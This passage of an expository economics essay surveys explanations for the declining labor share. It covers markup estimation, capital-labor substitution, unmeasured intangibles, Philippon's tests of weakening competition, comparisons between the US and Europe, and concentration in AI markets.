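In principle, every freely adjustable input should yield the same markup, so a markup calculated from materials should reveal the problem. Devesh Raval compared the two measures for American manufacturing and found that between 1970 and 2010, markups based on labor rose by about 90%, while those based on materials fell by about half. Growing employer power would produce such a gap, and Kirov and Traina's finding that manufacturing workers came to earn only half of what they add supports that explanation. But technology that lets firms produce the same output with fewer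 workers would also produce the gap, and Raval and Demirer interpret it this way. Kehrig and Vincent found that plants with low labor shares paid ordinary wages, but this does not rule out employer power, because a plant can pay ordinary wages and still pay its unusually productive workers far less than they add.

De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti (2026) defend the method in *The hitchhiker's guide to markup estimation*, arguing that accounts without prices can still be informative about trends in markups, even if the levels are wrong. Fernald and colleagues are less confident. Markups estimated from revenue alone have a correlation of 0.93 with true markups in simulations, but only 0.3 with estimates that use quantities in French data. Estimates based on consumers' choices, which avoid the formula, show markups falling in the American car industry between 1980 and 2018 but rising across more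 than 100 categories of consumer products between 2006 and 2019.

### When cheaper capital lowers the labor share

If part of the measured rise in markups is really a change in technology, the obvious candidate is capital deepening, meaning more machines, software or other capital per worker. Whether it lowers the labor share depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. With a constant *σ*, and firms that take the wage *w* and the cost of capital *r* as given,

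capital's share ÷ labor's share = *a* × (*r*/*w*)^(1 − *σ*)

where *a* is a constant that reflects technology. Suppose that labor receives 65% of income and capital 35%, and that capital then becomes 25% cheaper relative to labor. If *σ* is 1.25, firms end up with 43% more capital per worker. That more than makes up for the lower price, so they spend about 7% more on capital relative to wages, and the labor share falls to 63.3%. If *σ* is 0.75, they add only 24% more capital per worker. Relative spending on capital falls by 7%, and the labor share rises to 66.6%.

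Karabarbounis and Neiman compared countries and estimated that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor was about 1.25. The labor share had tended to fall further where the price of investment goods had fallen faster, and they attributed roughly half of the global decline to cheaper investment goods. Most other estimates of the elasticity are below one, which implies that cheaper capital should have raised the labor share. Robert Chirinko's 2008 survey put it between 0.4 and 0.6. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval used data on individual plants to estimate a value of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing as a whole.

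The American decline is also hard to explain this way, even if Karabarbounis and Neiman are right about the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.25, capital would have to become about 81% cheaper relative to labor for the labor share to fall from 65% to 55%. Computers have become that much cheaper, but buildings and vehicles have not.

An industry's initial capital intensity does not explain the link that Autor, Dorn and their coauthors found between concentration and a falling labor share. Controlling for it moved the coefficient in manufacturing only from −0.148 to −0.146, though the control does not capture machines that leading firms bought later.

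### Automation by the largest firms

If every firm can buy the same cheaper machines, the typical firm's labor share should fall. In the census data, however, it rose outside manufacturing, and within manufacturing it fell much less than the total labor share. Joachim Hubmer and Pascual Restrepo propose a model that could explain this. In it, a firm must pay a fixed cost for each task it automates, so when capital gets cheaper, large firms automate and the typical firm changes little. For example, a system that costs $10 million and saves 5% of a firm's wage bill every year pays for itself in a few months at a company with wages of $1 billion, but takes 20 years to do so at a company with wages of $10 million.

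This account fits several facts that the simple superstar story explains poorly. In it, the labor share falls at large firms as they grow, much as it does at Kehrig and Vincent's "rising stars". The method that Autor, Dorn and their coauthors used to divide up the decline would record much of this change as reallocation. And since automation reduces COGS relative to sales, the markup formula could count it as market power. Hubmer and Restrepo's mechanism is therefore more a reason why a firm might become a superstar than a rival to the superstar account. But it requires that firms can replace labor with capital readily enough once they have paid the fixed cost, and the low plant-level estimates of *σ* leave some doubt about that.

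### Profits or capital that nobody counted

If machines had taken labor's place, capital's share of income should have risen. Simcha Barkai tested this for American nonfinancial corporations by separating the cost of capital from profit. He multiplied the value of firms' capital by the return investors would require for holding it, and treated the income left after wages, taxes and this cost as pure profit. He found that the shares of labor and capital both fell over three decades while profit's share rose. Higher markups would produce this pattern, which is hard to explain if cheaper capital was the main cause of labor's falling share.

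But Barkai's profit estimate is also a residual. In 2019, Karabarbounis and Neiman called this leftover income "factorless income". Fernald and colleagues point out that it could be profit from market power, but it could also arise because economists have understated the return investors require, or because firms own capital missing from the statistics. Firms spend money building brands, customer lists and ways of organizing work, and accountants usually record that spending as an expense. Barkai considered missing capital and judged it an unlikely explanation for his result.

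The labor share also depends on how statisticians treat the intangible capital they do count. Suppose a company produces value added of $100 million and pays its workers $65 million, including $5 million to employees who write software for its own use. If statisticians treat the software as a current expense, the labor share is 65%. If they treat it as an investment, it adds $5 million to value added, and the labor share is 65/105, or 62%. If the company then moves more of its staff to writing software, until that work costs $10 million, the labor share falls to 59% with no change in total pay or in the company's other output.

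American statisticians began counting software as investment in 1999 and research and development in 2013, and they revised the figures for earlier years to match. Koh and coauthors attribute the measured decline in the labor share to this treatment. The decline is still real, because software and patents do earn income for their owners. But software has to be replaced within a few years, so part of capital's recorded gain only pays for replacing it.

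## Tests of weakening competition, in older industries and in AI

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, puts most of the blame on American policy. His 2019 book *The Great Reversal* argues that American markets were more competitive than European ones until the 1990s and are now less so. In his account, antitrust authorities let large companies merge, and those companies lobbied for rules that keep rivals out. With fewer competitors, they earned higher profits, invested less and left a smaller share of income to workers.

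Philippon's leading examples are telecoms and airlines. Philippon (2019) reports in *The Economics and Politics of Market Concentration* that Americans paid twice as much for fixed broadband in 2018 as the French or Germans, although internet access had been cheaper in the United States twenty years earlier. France's three established carriers had lobbied against a fourth, but it finally got a license in 2011, and prices halved within two years. In the United States, four mergers between 2008 and 2014 turned eight airlines into four.

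Philippon thinks some concentration is good. In *Regulating Market Power and Big Tech* (2024), he uses Walmart as an example, much as Dorn does. They disagree about whether good or harmful concentration has been more common since 2000.

### Good and bad concentration

Tougher competition and weaker competition can both leave an industry with fewer firms. Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *From Good to Bad Concentration?*, show why with a simple model of identical firms, in which

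number of firms = (margin × industry sales) ÷ (fixed cost + entry cost, per firm and year)

The margin is the share of sales left after marginal cost, so a markup of 1.25 gives a margin of 20%. In an industry with sales of $1 billion a year, that leaves $200 million. If each firm needs $20 million a year to cover its fixed costs and recover what it spent on entering, the industry can support ten firms. If buyers become more sensitive to price and the markup falls to 1.11, the margin drops to about 10% and only five firms can survive. The industry would also end up with five firms if the markup stayed at 1.25 and new regulations doubled what each firm has to recover.

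The paper distinguishes two good causes of concentration from a bad one. Buyers may have become more price-sensitive, as Autor, Dorn and their coauthors suggest, or returns to scale may have grown, as when software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. The bad cause is higher entry barriers. When firms differ in productivity, all three causes raise the survivors' profits, so Covarrubias and colleagues look at other measures.

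| Measure | Price-sensitive buyers | Returns to scale | Entry barriers | United States after 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity where concentration rises | Up | Up | Down | No clear link |
| Prices where concentration rises | Down | Down | Up | Up |
| Investment relative to firms' market value | Steady or up | Steady or up | Down | Down |
| Chance that a leading firm loses its place | Up | Possibly down | Down | Down |

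**Productivity.** Before 2000, a 10% rise in CR4 over five years was associated with about 1.9% more growth in total factor productivity. After 2000, it was associated with 0.4% less. The later figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the evidence is better for the link's disappearance than for the change to a negative correlation that Covarrubias and colleagues describe. Philippon writes that "a fair assessment is that we do not know for sure," because data on firms' prices and on the quality of labor are poor.

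The census study by Autor, Dorn and their coauthors found a weak positive link between concentration and productivity from 1982 to 2012. Covarrubias and colleagues suspect that part of such links is mechanical. In a narrow industry, the top four firms make about a third of the output. If one of them has a hit product, its sales raise both the industry's measured productivity and its concentration, even if concentration has no effect on productivity. They therefore prefer broad industries, where one firm's luck matters less, but this leaves them with only 94 observations before 2000 and 141 after.

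In more detailed industry data, with wages and labor productivity held constant, a 10% rise in the four largest firms' market share (CR4) went with prices about 1.6% higher after 2002, and with no increase before. This test is harsh on concentration, though, because holding productivity constant leaves out the main benefit that good concentration would bring, which is lower prices through higher productivity.

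Eeckhout, one of the economists who produced the markup estimates, raises a more basic objection in *The Great Reversal* (2020), a review of Philippon's book. Concentration results from costs, technology and buyers' tastes, which also affect prices and productivity directly. For that reason, economists who study individual industries gave up regressions on concentration in the 1980s. The objection applies equally to the correlations that Autor, Dorn and their coauthors report.

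The largest firms in each industry spent 59% of their operating profit on capital and research between 1980 and 1995, and 43% between 1996 and 2017. The smallest firms cut back less, from 60% to 52%. If the largest firms were pulling ahead because new technology suited them, they should have invested more.

Covarrubias and colleagues also use a natural experiment. Until 2001, Congress had to renew China's low tariffs every year, and a refusal would have brought back rates from a 1930 law. The threatened increase was much larger in some industries than in others because of those old rates, not because of the industries' recent technology. When the United States made the low rates permanent, competition grew most in the industries where the threatened increase had been largest. In those industries, the leading firms increased their capital faster than the rest. This is good evidence that competition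 makes leaders invest, but it does not establish that competition fell elsewhere. The episode also bears on the markup dispute because sales rose relative to cost of goods sold as competition increased. The usual formula would have shown this as an increase in market power.

In the 1980s, one of an industry's four largest firms had a 35% chance of dropping out of the top four within five years. That chance reached 40% around the dot-com boom and had fallen to 25% by the late 2010s. The fall counts against the explanation that buyers have become more price-sensitive, because such buyers would leave a leading firm sooner. It does not rule out growing returns to scale, which can keep leaders in place just as weaker competition can.

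To rule out that possibility, Covarrubias and colleagues cite estimates that returns to scale rose only from 0.78 before 2000 to 0.80 after. A value below 1 means that a firm that doubles all its inputs gets less than twice the output. That is a strange result for an economy with so much software, and according to the Cato Institute's summary of the underlying research, the industry estimates have limited statistical power.

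Telecoms, banking and airlines fit the entry-barrier explanation, while computer manufacturing fits the benign one. Data services and chemicals (including drugs) show strong signs of both, because patents and data can make a firm more productive and also keep rivals out.

### Do high profits still attract new firms?

Philippon's other main test concerns entry and uses Tobin's q, the market value of a firm divided by the book value of its assets. If q is 2, investors value the firm at twice what its assets cost, and other firms should want to build similar assets and share in the profits.

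From the 1960s to the late 1990s, when the median firm's Tobin's q in an industry rose by one unit, say from 1 to 2, the number of firms grew by about 10% over the next two years. Since 2000 the response has been close to zero. Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *The Failure of Free Entry*, attribute the change to lobbying and regulation, because regulation held back small firms relative to large ones, particularly in industries that lobby heavily.

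The test uses the median firm, so its result cannot be driven by a few exceptional firms that are very valuable in an industry where a newcomer would earn little, which is how the superstar account might otherwise explain it. Intangible capital is a bigger problem for the test. Suppose a company has a market value of $100 million and recorded assets of $50 million, but also owns $50 million worth of software and brands that its accountants never recorded as assets. Its q appears to be 2 but is really 1, so nobody has a reason to enter. As unrecorded capital has grown, measured q may have become a worse guide to the profits an entrant could expect.

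The two camps hold similar views on regulation. Dorn (2021), in *The rise of superstar firms*, warns that complicated rules can favor the largest firms, which spread the cost of compliance over many more customers.

### Is Europe different?

Philippon compares the United States with Europe to separate the effects of policy from those of technology. European firms can buy the same computers and software as American ones, so if technology caused the American trends, the same trends should have appeared in Europe. But Covarrubias and colleagues find that concentration, profit margins and the labor share stayed roughly stable there after 2000.

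Philippon and Gutiérrez attribute the difference to how European governments designed their common institutions. National politicians like to influence their own regulators but fear other countries' influence over a shared one. They therefore gave the European Union a more independent antitrust authority than any of them would have created at home.

Dorn reads the European record differently, concluding in a policy brief that weak American antitrust enforcement is unlikely to be the main cause. He cites industry data, balance sheets from 14 countries and company records from six, all with trends similar to the American ones. In Germany, labor's share fell from 73% in 1980 to just over 66% in 2010.

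Part of this disagreement is about dates. Dorn's German figures start in 1980, while Philippon's comparison starts in 2000, and a labor share that fell mainly before 2000 would fit both accounts. The concentration data also cover different firms. Covarrubias and colleagues divide the sales of an industry's eight largest listed companies by the industry's total output, which leaves private companies out of the top eight. Matej Bajgar and coauthors included private companies and counted all the subsidiaries of a business group as one firm. By their measure, concentration did rise in Europe, where the top eight's average share went from 21.5% to 25.1%, but it rose more than twice as much in North America, from 30.3% to 38.4%.

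Eeckhout makes a similar argument about markups. Philippon's main European database, Orbis, has few firms before 2000. In another database, which covers only listed companies, European markups rose between 1980 and 2000, paused for a decade and then rose again, as American ones did. A comparison that mostly covers the pause would miss the rise. But the pause is also a problem for Eeckhout's own account, because the steep fall in the American labor share after 2000 came mostly in the years when his markup series was flat.

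Eeckhout's figures also create a difficulty for Dorn. Average markups rose in both the United States and Europe, but the superstar mechanism was much stronger in the United States, where the rise came mainly from sales moving to firms with high markups. In Europe, it came mainly from firms at the top raising their markups.

Even an undisputed gap between the United States and Europe would not prove that policy caused it. European firms may have access to the same technology but use it less. De Loecker and Goldberg, in *The state of competition*, point out that the United States remains far more dynamic and produced the current wave of AI. If Europe has fewer superstar firms, its labor share would be steadier whatever its antitrust authorities did.

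### Weaker competition or successful competitors

Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, doubt that competition has declined widely. Yurukoglu also co-wrote the comment that restored the missing companies to the markup estimates. They argue that concentration within the usual industry categories cannot be used to judge market power, because those categories do not match markets. Imports also distort the figures. In the manufacturing industries with the most imports, Covarrubias and colleagues found that concentration rose by 6.7 points among domestic producers but by only 1.6 points once they counted foreign sales.

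Shapiro and Yurukoglu think many of the changes could reflect "competition in action", in which efficient firms adopt technology with high fixed costs and low marginal costs, and grow. Markups then rise because costs fall. They find better evidence of harm in studies of particular mergers. They think hospital mergers justify a stricter policy. The merger of the brewers Miller and Coors raised beer prices, but the record for airlines and retailers is mixed.

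In their reply, Baker and Scott Morton concede that the concentration data are uninformative, that long-run markups are hard to measure, and that no study proves lax enforcement caused a general rise in market power. They still blame enforcement in part, because the Supreme Court has made antitrust cases harder to win since the late 1970s and because researchers have found market power in many separate industries, from hospitals to online advertising. They acknowledge that this list is unsystematic, so it cannot establish a trend for the whole economy.

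The critics' better argument is that weak competition can harm buyers even when prices don't rise. Suppose a firm's marginal cost falls from $8 to $6 while its price stays at $10. The markup rises from 1.25 to 1.67. Buyers pay no more than before, but stronger rivals might have forced the firm to cut its price to $8. A markup that rises because costs fell can therefore still reflect weak competition, and the investment that lowered the costs may itself discourage new firms from entering. Because technology and weak enforcement can work together, any attempt to assign each a percentage of the labor share's decline is doubtful.

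### AI markets

Dorn has applied the superstar argument to big technology companies. In a Swiss radio interview reported in Lago's *Are Meta and Co. to blame for income inequality?* (2022), he said that they pay well, but that their "quasi-monopoly" earns them far more than they pay in wages. His comments on AI have been about jobs. In 2024 he saw no revolution under way, according to Stöcklin's *We will not be redundant* (2024).

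Philippon's tests give different results for different parts of the AI industry. Among developers of the most advanced models, new companies have been able to enter. De Loecker and Goldberg point out that OpenAI was a small nonprofit when it made its breakthrough, using ideas that Google had developed but not brought to market. A handful of large companies now dominate, but they compete fiercely, and Meta has recruited aggressively from OpenAI.

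Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, also describe fierce competition among the leading developers. Their evidence includes intense price competition and a newcomer that reached the top in 17 months, according to an online summary, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*. Markups are harder to judge. A developer can charge well above the cost of answering one more request and still lose money because of the fixed cost of training, so even a loss would not prove that markups are low.

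Fixed costs are the main reason to expect fewer competitors later. More computing power improves models predictably, so developers keep buying more of it. In late 2024 the effective computing power used in training was growing tenfold a year, according to *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Korinek. Korinek and Vipra warn that economies of scale may concentrate the market. In the entry model above, the market supports only a few firms when price competition is intense and fixed costs are large, unless sales grow faster than the cost of building a competitive AI model.

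The suppliers look less competitive. A second online summary, also titled *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, describes the chipmaker Nvidia as a near-monopoly. In cloud computing, a newcomer has to pay for data centers before it can sell anything. Developers also have growing incentives to combine with suppliers of chips and data, according to *AI monopolies*, the journal Economic Policy's notice of the same study. Google and Amazon already build their own models while renting computers to rival developers, so they could favor themselves.

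The firms that use AI matter more for the labor share because they employ far more people. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured firms' AI investment from employees' résumés. Sales and employment grew at firms that invested more, and their industries became more concentrated, according to Northwest Education's *Investing in AI Boosts Firm Growth*. These results fit the superstar account, although a firm's labor share does not necessarily fall if it hires as it grows.

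Newer Danish evidence links AI adoption to weaker employment at small firms rather than large ones. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed firms that first used AI in 2023. These firms were larger than average. By late 2025, their employment had fallen 11% further behind its earlier trend than other firms' employment had. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers. If large firms were automating first, as Hubmer and Restrepo's model predicts, the gap should have appeared among the large adopters.
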